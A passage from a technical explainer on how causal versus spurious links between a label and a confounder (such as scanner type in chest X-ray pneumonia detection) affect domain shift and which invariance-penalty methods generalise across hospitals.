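# How causal and spurious links between a label and a confounder decide which domain-generalisation methods work

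## What does it mean for a label and a confounder to be linked causally or spuriously?

Domain generalisation means training a machine-learning model on data from some places, such as hospitals, websites or regions of the world, so that it works in places it has not seen. The literature calls these places sites, domains or environments. Models often do worse at a new site. One common reason is that they rely on a recorded attribute, such as scanner type or patient age, that was correlated with the right answer at the training sites. The attribute may cause the answer, result from it, or be correlated with it without either causing the other. These cases can look alike in the training data but differ at a new site, so a method that works for one can fail for another.

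Pneumonia detection on chest X-rays is a well-studied example. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. A neural network trained on pooled images from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of images) than at the NIH (1.2%). Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

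The type of scanner is visible in the image too. A separate network distinguished Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken in the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department, without error on 6,254 test images. Zech and colleagues later found that the two departments used machines from different makers and that the archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours. Pneumonia was also more common among ward patients (41.1%) than emergency patients (32.8%).

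None of this proves that a pneumonia model uses the scanner. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a model may not rely on an association in its data, even if the scanner can be decoded from its internal representation. Testing for reliance requires manipulating the cue or breaking its association with the label. Zech and colleagues did this for the hospital, using training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between two hospitals. When pneumonia prevalence was 5% at each, the model had a similar AUC on new images from the training hospitals (0.739) and from Indiana (0.732). When prevalence was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana, which is good evidence that the model relied on the hospital. They raise the possibility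 that models also rely on portable scanners but don't test it, though *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites work in which diagnostic models exploited the manufacturer of an MRI scanner.

### Causal graphs and the three kinds of path

The problem has four variables. The label Y is what the model must predict, here whether the patient has pneumonia. The input X is what the model receives, here the image. The confounder Z is a recorded attribute that affects the input and is associated with the label, here the type of scanner. E is the site.

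A causal graph joins such variables with arrows, and never in a loop. As Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, define it, A → B means that forcing A to a different value, with all else constant, changes the likelihood of B. Each variable has a mechanism, the conditional distribution of that variable given its direct causes. The joint distribution of all the variables is the product of these mechanisms, a rule that Sanchez, Voisey and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning for Healthcare and Precision Medicine*, set out for medical data. If pneumonia and scanner type both shape the image and have nothing else to do with each other, the graph is Y → X ← Z and

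P(X, Y, Z) = P(Y) · P(Z) · P(X | Y, Z).

If pneumonia also influences the choice of scanner, P(Z | Y) replaces P(Z).

Graphs are useful because they show which variables are independent. A and B are conditionally independent given C, written A ⊥ B | C, when someone who already knows C learns nothing more about A from B, so that P(A | B, C) = P(A | C). Whether this holds depends on the paths between A and B, which are built from three basic shapes. Castro and colleagues illustrate these shapes with skin cancer.

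In a chain, one variable acts on another through a third, as in sunlight → damage to skin cells → skin cancer. Conditioning on the middle variable blocks the path, so sunlight and cancer are associated overall but not among people with the same cell damage.

In a fork, the middle variable is a common cause of the other two. For example, sunlight both damages skin cells and raises vitamin D (cell damage ← sunlight → vitamin D). People with more vitamin D therefore have more skin damage, even though taking vitamin D pills would not affect their skin. Here too, conditioning on the middle variable, sunlight, removes the association.

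A collider is a common effect of two variables, as cell damage is in sunlight → cell damage ← genetic predisposition. Sunlight and predisposition are independent to begin with, but conditioning on the damage makes them dependent. If a person with badly damaged skin has hardly been in the sun, a genetic predisposition becomes more likely. Conditioning on a variable further downstream of the damage also makes them dependent.

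Two variables are independent when every path between them is blocked. In the graph Y → X ← Z, the image X is a collider, which blocks the path between the label Y and the confounder Z unless we condition on X. For example, a hazy patch on an X-ray may come from pneumonia or from a quirk of the portable machine. Once we have seen the patch, learning that the machine was portable makes pneumonia less likely. Any model that predicts Y from X conditions on X, so Z can carry useful information about Y even in a hospital where the choice of scanner has nothing to do with the disease.

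### How the label and the confounder come to go together

**A hidden common cause (Y ← S → Z).** Suppose that staff triage arriving patients by risk factors such as frailty (S), and that frail patients get a portable scan. Frailty also makes pneumonia more likely, so pneumonia and portable scans are correlated even though neither causes the other. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning via Conditional Prevalence Adjustment*, use triage in this way to explain how the strength of such a link can vary between hospitals, which may run different triage systems. Conditioning on S would remove the association, but S is typically absent from the data.

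**The label causes the confounder (Y → Z).** Pneumonia can make a patient too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so staff have to bring a portable machine to the bed. A disease can also cause the confounder through its treatment. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues warn that a model may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse, and then miss the condition in new patients who have no tube yet. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, find this link in two popular benchmarks. In Waterbirds, the makers of the data set chose a land or water background for each bird based on its label. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, words such as "not" appear because the second sentence has to contradict the first.

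**The confounder causes the label (Z → Y).** Age, for example, raises the risk of melanoma. Nguyen and colleagues call age "arguably a possible cause" in the skin-image archive they use, but say that the lesion's location on the body may have only a spurious association with the diagnosis. A single data set can therefore contain confounders with different links to the same label. Kaur and colleagues exclude confounders that cause the label, because they define their attributes as things that do not cause it. That restriction is reasonable for scanner settings but not for age and many other patient characteristics.

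**Sample selection.** Y and Z can be unrelated in the population but associated in the data because of how the data were collected. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a film review data set that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, genre and score become associated in the sample. Inclusion is a collider (score → inclusion ← genre), and any analysis of the sample conditions on it.

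The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle covers only part of this list. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which, if two variables are dependent, the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or they share a cause. This is a sensible starting point for a population, but a data set is usually a selected part of a population, and selection can make two variables dependent even when none of these three relations holds.

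Data alone are often not enough to distinguish these structures. In an invented hospital archive of 1,000 patients, 400 have pneumonia, of whom 260 had a portable scan and 140 a fixed one. Of the 600 without pneumonia, 240 had a portable scan and 360 a fixed one. Each of the following processes produces these numbers on average.

| Link | A process that yields the same archive |
|---|---|
| Y ← S → Z | Half the patients are frail. Pneumonia affects 60% of the frail and 20% of the others. Staff give a portable scan to 80% of the frail and 20% of the others, whether or not they have pneumonia. |
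| Y → Z | 40% of patients have pneumonia. Staff give a portable scan to 65% of them and to 40% of the others. |
| Z → Y | Half the patients get a portable scan, and the machine spreads infection from bed to bed. Pneumonia follows in 52% of them and in 28% of the others. |
| Selection | Of 2,000 patients, 800 have pneumonia, and half of the ill and half of the well get a portable scan. With pneumonia, the archive keeps 65% of the portable scans and 35% of the fixed ones; without it, 40% and 60%. |

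If the image depends on pneumonia and scanner in the same way in all four cases, the images also match, and a larger sample from the same hospital would not help distinguish the cases. Jones and Glocker (2025) state in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* that for any training set one can construct opposing causal models that fit it equally well. Choosing between them requires knowledge of how the hospital works. It helps to imagine curing the pneumonia while leaving the frailty unchanged. If the patient would still get a portable scan, the link runs through frailty; if not, pneumonia causes the choice of scanner.

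Even experts can disagree about which type of link is present. Kaur and colleagues mention a medical data set in which patients who were lying down were more likely to be ill, and they classify position and disease as sharing a common cause. One could equally argue that the disease made patients lie down, which would make it a case of Y → Z. The type of link is surely easier to establish than a full causal graph, as Kaur and colleagues claim, but it can still be unclear.

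### Strict and loose uses of "confounder" and "spurious"

In the strict sense, a confounder is a variable that causes two others and so creates an association between them that is not the effect of either on the other. Paul and colleagues adopt this definition and note that the term also has a looser statistical use. Under the strict definition, a confounder Z must cause both the label Y and the input X. Age causes both in an example from Sanchez and colleagues, where the label is Alzheimer's disease and the input is a brain scan. The brain shrinks in normal ageing, and the disease, which also shrinks it, generally appears late in life.

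The strict sense of "confounder" comes from the different problem of measuring how much one variable affects another. Measuring the effect of pneumonia (Y) on an X-ray (X) requires accounting for back-door paths, which are paths between Y and X that start with an arrow into Y. They carry association that isn't part of Y's effect on X. When the scanner (Z) causes Y, the back-door path is Y ← Z → X. When a hidden variable S causes both Y and Z, the path is Y ← S → Z → X. Strictly speaking, S is then the confounder, because it causes the label directly and the image through the scanner. Z only lies on the path, but conditioning on it still blocks the path.

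When Y causes Z, the path is Y → Z → X. It starts with an arrow out of Y, so it is not a back-door path, and Z is a mediator, a variable through which Y exerts part of its effect. Conditioning on Z then removes part of the real effect of pneumonia (Y) on the image (X), which comes from changing the machine (Z) that takes it. Under selection, Y and Z both affect inclusion in the sample, so the path is Y → inclusion ← Z → X. This path also starts with an arrow out of Y, so it is not a back-door path either, but it carries association without causation because the sample conditions on inclusion, which is a collider.

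Machine-learning papers rarely use "confounder" this strictly. The causal graph in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) shows the confounder as a separate variable that affects both the diagnosis and a second attribute, but in the paper's experiments the word refers to that second attribute, such as the patient's sex. Nguyen and colleagues use "confounding variable" for Z under every kind of link. This broad sense, a recorded attribute that affects the input and is associated with the label, is the practical one for prediction, because a model trained on the invented archive above would learn the same association from all four processes, whatever a statistician would call Z. However, the word used this way doesn't indicate the kind of link, so one has to state that separately.

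The meaning of "spurious" has changed even more. In statistics, an association between two variables is spurious if neither causes the other, whether it comes from coincidence, a third variable or selection. A hidden common cause and a selected sample therefore both give a spurious link between Y and Z, and the other two structures give a causal one. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 65 machine-learning papers and found that very few relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead called a correlation spurious when it was irrelevant to the task, failed to generalise, was not what a human would use, or did harm. Veitch and colleagues also begin with an informal definition, a model's dependence on something "that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter". Kaur and colleagues call the backgrounds in Waterbirds spurious attributes,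 although they say the label causes the backgrounds.

The loose usage can lead readers to infer wrongly that spurious links are the unreliable ones. In Bell and Wang's counterexample, the range of the tides and the brightness of the night have no effect on each other, but both follow the phase of the moon. Their association is spurious, yet it will hold as long as the moon exists. The link between pneumonia and portable scans, in contrast, may be causal and still disappear at a hospital that takes every patient to the radiology department.

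### Does the label cause the input, or the input the label?

The label Y can also be a cause or an effect of the input X. In anti-causal prediction, the label causes the input, as when a model diagnoses a disease from an image of its effects. In causal prediction, the input causes the label. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. The biopsy result for a skin lesion would not change, so predicting it from a photograph is anti-causal. A dermatologist's verdict of "benign" or "suspicious" after looking at the same lesion might well change, so predicting that verdict from the same photograph is causal.

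The test does not always give a clear answer. A label taken from a radiologist's report depends on the image, but may also depend on blood tests that reflect the disease more directly. In the pneumonia study, Zech and colleagues took their labels from written reports, and at Mount Sinai they counted an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility. The image X is an effect of Y if Y is the disease, but one of the causes of Y if Y is the mention in the report.

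That answer does not settle how Y and Z are linked. Veitch and colleagues give an example for each causal direction, both from online reviews and both with an association between Y and Z that comes from a common cause or selection. In the first, a model predicts from the text of a product review how many readers will vote it helpful. The text causes the votes, and sentiment is the confounder. If books attract both kinder reviews and more generous voters than clothes do, product type is a common cause of sentiment and votes. In the second, the model predicts a reviewer's star rating from the text of a film review. The rating causes the text, and genre is the confounder, since fans of romantic comedies may rate all films more highly than horror fans do.

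Papers conflate the two questions partly because they use the word "causal" for both. Castro and colleagues call a task "causal" when X causes Y. Kaur and colleagues call a shift "causal" when Y causes the attribute. Nguyen and colleagues call a correlation "causal" when Y causes Z or Z causes Y, although their method is meant only for anti-causal tasks. A reader who treats these as the same property will apply results to problems they do not cover.

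### The stable mechanism

To learn anything at one site that holds at another, one has to assume that something stays the same. For anti-causal tasks the usual candidate is the process that produces the input. Nguyen and colleagues assume that P(X | Y, Z) is the same at every site, or in the notation of independence,

X ⊥ E | Y, Z.

In the running example, this means that X-rays of patients with pneumonia who had a portable scan should differ only by chance between one hospital and another. The same should hold for the other three combinations of disease and scanner. The proportion of patients in each group can differ between hospitals by any amount.

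The reasoning, as Sanchez and colleagues explain, is that mechanisms are separate modules, so a change in one does not alter the others. A new triage policy, for example, changes who gets which scanner but not how X-rays pass through an inflamed lung. This assumption can fail, for instance if two hospitals record the same scanner type but process the images differently.

This assumption is also weaker than it may sound, because it does not make P(Y | X) stable. The probability of pneumonia given a certain image depends on how common pneumonia is among the patients who get that kind of scan, which can differ between hospitals. Where the input causes the label, a different assumption is natural. Kaur and colleagues, whose main analysis concerns that direction, assume that the probability of the label given the input features that cause it is stable.

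With a stable P(X | Y, Z), the data at any site E split into two factors:

P(X, Y, Z | E) = P(X | Y, Z) · P(Y, Z | E).

The first factor is the same at all sites. The sites differ only in the second factor, the joint distribution of the label Y and the confounder Z, and the link between Y and Z determines how that distribution can change.

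## What changes between sites under each kind of link?

One can split the joint distribution of the label Y and the confounder Z at a site in two ways:

P(Y, Z | E) = P(Y | E) · P(Z | Y, E) = P(Z | E) · P(Y | Z, E).

Both hold at every site regardless of what causes what, so we can't tell from algebra alone which part will differ at the next hospital. A causal graph helps only if we also assume something about how sites come to differ.

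*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) assumes that mechanisms are separate modules. With one cause and one effect, either P(cause) or P(effect | cause) can then change without the other. P(effect) and P(cause | effect) usually change together, because each depends on both the cause's distribution and the mechanism. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) illustrates this with a toy example in which a child places a ball on a sloping track and light barriers measure its speed on the flat stretch below. Starting the ball higher up changes the distribution of starting positions, which are the cause, but not the physics that determines the speed. To change the distribution of speeds while keeping P(position | speed) the same, someone would have to alter both the child's behaviour and the speed measurement.

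For larger graphs, *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) proposes the sparse mechanism shift principle, which says that small changes in a distribution usually affect only some of the causal factors. This working assumption can fail in real hospitals. Butler, Riley and colleagues think that in medicine several components usually shift at once (*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, 2026). Even so, starting with one change at a time is easiest.

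### The factors that can move

If a hidden common cause S links the label and the confounder, the joint distribution at a site is

P(Y, Z | E) = Σₛ P(s | E) · P(Y | s, E) · P(Z | s, E).

When S is frailty, hospitals can differ in how many frail patients they receive, how often frailty leads to pneumonia, and how triage staff assign portable scans.

If the label causes the confounder, the causal factors are P(Y | E) and P(Z | Y, E), so hospitals can differ in how common pneumonia is or in how it affects the choice of scanner. If the confounder causes the label, the factors are P(Z | E) and P(Y | Z, E), so hospitals can differ in how common each value of the confounder is among patients or in how much that value raises the risk of disease.

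Under selection, the rule for inclusion can also change between sites. Suppose the invented archive of 1,000 patients was selected from a larger group in which pneumonia and scanner type are unrelated. A model trained on the archive would still learn that pneumonia is more common among patients with portable scans. If the hospital used the model on all its patients, that association would no longer hold, although nothing about the patients or the scanners had changed.

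The other three links behave differently in the same archive. Each row of the table changes one factor in the archive, always the distribution of a variable with no causes in the graph.

| Change | Ill | Portable | Ill, if portable | Ill, if fixed | Portable, if ill | Portable, if well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the archive) | 40% | 50% | 52% | 28% | 65% | 40% |
| Z → Y: portable scans fall to 20% | 33% | 20% | 52% | 28% | 32% | 14% |
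| Y → Z: pneumonia falls to 10% | 10% | 42.5% | 15% | 6% | 65% | 40% |
| Y ← S → Z: frail patients fall to 10% | 24% | 26% | 32% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

### When only the distribution of a cause moves

**Z causes Y, and only P(Z) moves.** The probability of the label given both the image and the confounder then stays the same. By Bayes' rule,

P(Y | X, Z, E) = P(X | Y, Z) · P(Y | Z) / Σᵧ P(X | y, Z) · P(y | Z),

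and nothing on the right depends on the site. Von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog (2018), in *Semi-Generative Modelling*, derive this result for predicting a disease from its risk factors and its symptoms. Regions may differ in how many people smoke, but one would not necessarily expect that to change how smoking causes the disease or how the disease causes symptoms. Their method assumes that risk factors do not affect symptoms directly, but they note that the invariance itself does not need this. That matters here, because a confounder does affect the image.

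For a model that receives only the image, the target is an average over the possible values of the confounder, P(Y | X, E) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) · P(z | X, E), and the weights depend on P(Z | E). If the image determines Z, the weights are 0 and 1 at every site, so P(Y | X) also stays the same while P(X) changes, which is called covariate shift. If the image is ambiguous about Z, P(Y | X) can change somewhat.

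A model can perform worse at a new site even when P(Y | X) is stable. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that a model trained on limited data tends to fit best where training cases were dense, and the new site's cases may lie elsewhere. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, simulated data streams from three known graphs and repeatedly altered one component. When they changed only the distribution of a variable without causes, a decision tree's accuracy usually stayed level in two of the graphs but fell in the third. When they changed a mechanism inside the graph, accuracy dropped and then recovered as the tree learned from the new cases.

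**Y causes Z, and only P(Y) moves.** The distribution of images for each label is

P(X | Y, E) = Σ_z P(X | Y, z) · P(z | Y),

which again does not depend on the site. This is plain label shift, in which P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. P(Y | X) does change, but in a simple way. The odds of disease for any given image are multiplied by the new overall odds of disease divided by the old ones. In the table, the overall odds fall from 40:60 to 10:90, a factor of one sixth. The odds of pneumonia after a portable scan therefore fall from 52:48 to about 18:100, which is the 15% shown.

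Definitions of label shift vary. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, requires P(X | Y) to stay the same, as do Schölkopf and colleagues, who call it prior probability shift. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), comparing shifts in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, instead say that P(Y | X) stays the same. If P(Y | X) did stay the same, correcting the odds would be a mistake.

**A common cause of Y and Z moves.** Here P(Y), P(Z), P(Y | Z) and P(Z | Y) can all change, even if S acts on Y and Z exactly as before. The reason is that learning Z gives information about S, and how much it gives depends on how common each value of S is:

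P(Y | Z, E) = Σₛ P(Y | s) · P(s | Z, E), where P(s | Z, E) ∝ P(Z | s) · P(s | E).

All six percentages in the last row of the table differ from those in the archive, though only the number of frail patients has changed. Barboza and colleagues give a similar example, in which severely ill patients are more likely to get a treatment and less likely to recover. A change in the mix of severity then alters the association between treatment and recovery, even though the treatment works as well as before.

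In *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, Jiang and Veitch (2022) define their problem as one where the causal structure is fixed and sites differ only in the distribution of the hidden common cause. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) use the same graph in *Beyond Invariance* and observe that neither covariate shift nor label shift holds in it. Label shift does hold for the pair (Y, Z), because P(Y, Z) changes while P(X | Y, Z) stays the same.

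P(Y | Z) can stay the same between sites even when the distribution of the common cause S changes. If staff gave a portable scan to every frail patient and to nobody else, scanner type would match frailty exactly, and P(Y | Z) would equal P(Y | S) whatever the proportion of frail patients. P(Y | Z) can change when the confounder reflects the common cause imperfectly, or when the common cause's effects change.

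In the archive, the odds of pneumonia after a portable scan are about 2.8 times the odds after a fixed one. This odds ratio stays at 2.8 when only P(Z) changes under Z → Y and when only P(Y) changes under Y → Z, but it drops to about 1.8 when the share of frail patients falls. Tasche studies shifts in which the ratio of the new density to the old is a function of X times a function of Y, and shows that these are exactly the shifts that a sequence of covariate and label shifts can produce. If the image reveals the scanner type, a change in P(Y, Z) belongs to this class only if it preserves the odds ratio. No combination of covariate and label shifts can therefore reproduce the last row of the table.

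It also follows that the graph alone does not determine the type of shift. Suppose a model predicts a disease from demographic features and symptoms. If two hospitals differ only in their demographics, the probability of disease given all the features is the same at both, as the derivation by von Kügelgen and colleagues shows. This is covariate shift. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) considers the same task but concludes that neither covariate shift nor label shift applies, because the disease does not cause the demographics and the symptoms do not cause the disease. That conclusion is wrong when only the demographics differ, but right if the risk of disease within each demographic group also differs between the hospitals.

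### When a causal mechanism changes strength

So far we have assumed that the mechanisms are the same at every site. This is hard to believe about how hospitals choose scanners, because they follow different policies.

If Y causes Z and P(Z | Y) changes, then P(X | Y) changes too, because the images of ill patients now contain a different mix of scanners. This is no longer label shift, so correcting for the disease's new prevalence is not enough. Butler and colleagues give an example in which lung cancer causes weight loss. If a health service extends screening to more people, it finds some cancers earlier, when patients are less sick, so the average weight loss among diagnosed patients can change. Kaur and colleagues define their problem by a changing P(Z | Y). In the simplest version they hold P(Y) constant, so success there does not show that a method can handle label shift.

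If Z causes Y and P(Y | Z) changes, the formula for P(Y | X, Z) gains a term that depends on the site. Tan and colleagues call this provenance shift when Z is the source of a text. In one of their examples, a system detects goals-of-care discussions in clinical notes. The training notes come from palliative care specialists, who have such discussions often, and from a random sample of emergency admissions. If the specialists later screen all patients, the share of their notes with such a discussion falls, and the system will overestimate that share. In another example, a site picks notes likely to mention substance abuse for the training data and later stops doing so. This has the same effect on P(Y | Z). Tan and colleagues also draw it as Z → Y, but it seems closer to sample selection.

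When the label and the confounder share a cause S, sites may differ in how S affects one of them. Butler and colleagues discuss predicting severe dementia within two years from inputs that include a prescription for the drug donepezil. Some clinics prescribe it only once symptoms are advanced, so severe dementia soon follows. A model trained there learns that a prescription strongly predicts severe dementia, but the link is much weaker in a clinic that prescribes the drug at the first signs of dementia. Here S is the current stage of the disease, which affects both prescription and outcome, and the clinics differ in P(Z | S), the probability of a prescription at a given stage.

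Ordinary training, which minimises average error on the pooled data, works poorly under such changes. Tan and colleagues trained text classifiers on pairs of sources in which the label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, then varied that ratio in the test data from 1:10 to 10:1. They kept the overall shares of labels and sources fixed at one half, so that only the link changed. They measured accuracy in the group where the classifier did worst. Across three data sets, a linear fit on the strength of the link explained 86%, 94% and 97% of the variation in this accuracy, which was generally higher the closer the test ratio was to the training ratio. When the training ratio was reversed in the test data, this accuracy averaged 0.83 for detecting drug abuse in notes, 0.51 for hate speech and 0.37 for predicting death in hospital. Because they produced the shifts by resampling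 existing data, these results do not depend on whether the source causes the label.

The same change in P(Y | X) can thus come from a changed mechanism, a shift in a common cause or selection, and Butler and colleagues stress that each needs a different remedy. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, makes the same point about the related problem of using a treatment effect measured in one population to work out the effect in another. The formula required depends on whether the populations differ in age, in how a recorded variable depends on age, or in how that variable depends on the treatment.

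### Six types of site

Nguyen and colleagues sort sites into six types, E1 to E6, all with the same stable P(X | Y, Z).

| Type | Link between label and confounder |
|---|---|
| E1 | Strong, through a hidden common cause |
| E2 | None |
| E3 | Weak, through a hidden common cause |
| E4 | Through a hidden common cause, with a different P(Y) |
| E5 | The label causes the confounder |
| E6 | The confounder causes the label |

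They argue that most earlier methods assume training sites of type E1 and test sites of type E2, which is a narrow choice. A model that ignores the confounder discards useful information at an E3 site, where a different triage system has weakened the link without removing it.

Nguyen and colleagues describe E4 as label shift, which is true only in a loose sense. Strict label shift requires P(Z | Y) and P(X | Y) to stay the same. In E4, P(Y) changes because a further hidden cause of the label changes. This generally also changes the mix of frail and robust people among the ill, which changes P(Z | Y) and P(X | Y).

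In the list, E1 to E4 share one graph and differ in the strength of the link or in the prevalence, while E5 and E6 have different graphs and do not specify which of their factors changes. The synthetic experiments by Nguyen and colleagues specify the change with a single coefficient, β, which is 0.9 and 0.7 at the training sites and 0.3 at the test site. Their equations imply that several factors change at once. Under Y → Z, lowering β from 0.9 to 0.3 reduces the share of cases with Y = 1 from 48% to 3%. It also reduces the share of positive cases with Z = 1 from 91% to 59% and raises the share of negative cases with Z = 1 from 9% to 41%. Under Z → Y, P(Z = 1) is one half at every site, while P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) falls from 96% to 7%. With a common cause, S has the same distribution everywhere and β changes its effects. The experiments therefore test changes in mechanisms under all three links,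 but not the milder cases in which only P(Z) changes under Z → Y or only P(Y) changes under Y → Z.

Label frequencies differ at least as much between sites in real archives. In the skin-image archive that Nguyen and colleagues use, the share of melanomas ranges from almost none in the Massachusetts images to 40% in one of two Barcelona sets. In their three chest X-ray collections, pneumonia makes up 5%, 8% and 64% of the images, partly because in two of the collections they kept only images without any finding as negative cases. P(Y) therefore differs between sites, but we can't tell from these percentages which mechanism is responsible.

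### A worked example

Suppose a sign T, such as a hazy patch, appears on the X-rays of 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. Given the diagnosis, T is independent of the scanner, and the image always shows which scanner was used. In the training data, half the patients had a portable scan (Z = 1). Of these, 90% are ill, compared with 10% of the patients who had a fixed scan.

All three graphs can produce these data:

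- **Common cause:** Half the patients are frail, and 90% of the frail and 10% of the others are ill. Staff give a portable scan to all frail patients and to nobody else.
- **Y → Z:** Half the patients are ill. Staff give a portable scan to 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy.
- **Z → Y:** Half the patients get a portable scan, and the machine spreads so much infection that 90% of them fall ill, against 10% of the others.

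A model that minimises error on these data will predict illness after a portable scan and health after a fixed one, whether or not the sign is present. The sign is four times as common among the ill, so seeing it multiplies the odds of illness by four, and not seeing it divides them by four. After a portable scan the odds start at 9:1 and are still 9:4 if the sign is absent. After a fixed scan they start at 1:9 and reach only 4:9 if the sign is present. The model is right in 90% of cases, compared with 80% for a model that uses only the sign.

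At a new site, the accuracy of the scanner rule is P(Z = 1) · P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) + P(Z = 0) · P(Y = 0 | Z = 0). The sign rule is right for 80% of ill people and 80% of healthy people, so its accuracy is 0.8 whatever the mix of patients and scanners.

| New site | Scanner rule | Sign rule |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause: 70% of patients with a portable scan are ill, 30% of the others | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Common cause: 50% and 50% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
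| Common cause: 10% and 90% | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Z → Y: only the share of portable scans changes | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Y → Z: only the share of ill patients changes, to 10% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Y → Z or Z → Y: the mechanism weakens until Y and Z are independent, with half the patients ill | 0.5 | 0.8 |

In the common-cause rows, a change in triage policy is enough to change how often patients with a portable scan are ill. If staff give portable scans to 75% of frail patients and 25% of the others, 70% of patients with a portable scan are ill. The figure falls to 50% if staff ignore frailty, and to 10% if they give portable scans only to patients who are not frail, in which case the scanner rule is wrong nine times out of ten.

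When only P(Z) moves under Z → Y, the scanner rule keeps its lead of ten points, so avoiding the confounder would be a mistake. The rule also keeps its accuracy lead when only P(Y) moves under Y → Z, but its accuracy stays at exactly 0.9 only because its error rate is 10% among both the ill and the healthy. With 10% of patients ill, calling everyone healthy is also right 90% of the time, but it misses every ill patient, while the scanner rule finds 90% of them. The model's probabilities are now wrong, however. It gives patients with a portable scan an average chance of illness of about 83%, when the true figure is now 50%, so a hospital that used the probabilities to decide on treatment would treat many healthy people.

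The last row shows why a causal link does not guarantee that the scanner rule will work at a new hospital. If the new hospital chooses scanners without regard to pneumonia, or its machines no longer spread infection, the rule does no better than chance. A model is protected when the particular factor it relies on stays the same between sites.

Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in real images when they varied the link between label and confounder in coloured handwritten digits and chest X-rays. The AUC of an ordinary model fell smoothly as the link moved away from its training value, while the performance of models trained to ignore the confounder stayed about the same. In *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms*, Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019) found, in simulated and real data, that models that rely only on stable relations do better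 in the worst case, but models that use unstable ones can do better on average.

In the worked example, the training data can't be used to tell which rule is safe, because all three processes produce the same patients, scanners and images. Under each of them, the scanner rule would win a held-out test at the training hospital by 0.9 to 0.8. Tan and colleagues found that such tests can mislead in practice too. Across five training runs of the same method, accuracy on data like the training data did not reliably predict accuracy once the link had reversed. The ordinary model did not perform satisfactorily even when they used the reversed data to choose when to stop training.

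Data from several sites are more informative than data from one, because they show which factors vary between sites. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) uses such changes to infer the direction of causal links, assuming that few mechanisms change at a time. But a factor that happened to be the same at every training hospital can still differ at a new one.

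## Which independence should a model be trained to satisfy?

Many methods try to stop a model from relying on the confounder by adding a penalty to ordinary training. A network turns the input X into a representation φ(X), which is a list of numbers, and predicts the label from those numbers. With the penalty, training minimises

average error + λ · D,

where D measures how far the representation is from satisfying a chosen independence, and λ is the weight of the penalty. With λ = 0 this is ordinary training. With a very large λ the model may give the same answer for every input, because a constant is independent of everything.

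The methods differ in the independence they aim for. Kaur and colleagues group well-known algorithms under three constraints.

| Constraint | Meaning | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal: φ(X) ⊥ E | The representation has the same distribution at every site. | MMD, DANN, CORAL |
| Conditional: φ(X) ⊥ E given Y | Among cases with the same label, the representation has the same distribution at every site. | C-MMD, CDANN |
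| Sufficiency: Y ⊥ E given φ(X) | Cases with the same representation have the same probability of each label at every site. | IRM, VREx |

DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) trains a second network to predict the site from the representation, while training the first network to make those predictions fail. CORAL (correlation alignment) matches the covariances of the representation between sites. CDANN and C-MMD work like DANN and MMD, but separately for each label. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) looks for a representation on which the same predictor has the lowest error at every training site. VREx (variance risk extrapolation) penalises differences in average error between sites. In general, the IRM and VREx conditions are weaker than full sufficiency.

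MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions P and Q. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, define its square as

MMD²(P, Q) = sup_h (E_P[h] − E_Q[h])²,

where h ranges over a class of smooth functions of limited size. It is the largest gap between the two distributions' averages that any function in the class can produce. In practice one computes it from a kernel k, which measures how similar two values are:

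MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(u, u′)] + E[k(v, v′)] − 2E[k(u, v)],

with u and u′ drawn independently from P, and v and v′ from Q. If values from different groups are as similar on average as values from the same group, the distance is zero. With a Gaussian kernel this happens only when P and Q are identical.

If the training data include the confounder, the penalty can use Z in place of the site E. For a binary confounder, Veitch and colleagues define the marginal penalty as the MMD between the model's outputs f(X) for Z = 0 and for Z = 1. Their conditional penalty computes this distance within each label and sums the results. Wang and colleagues extend this to a continuous confounder by dividing its values into bins and comparing every pair of bins.

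### Why the constraints conflict

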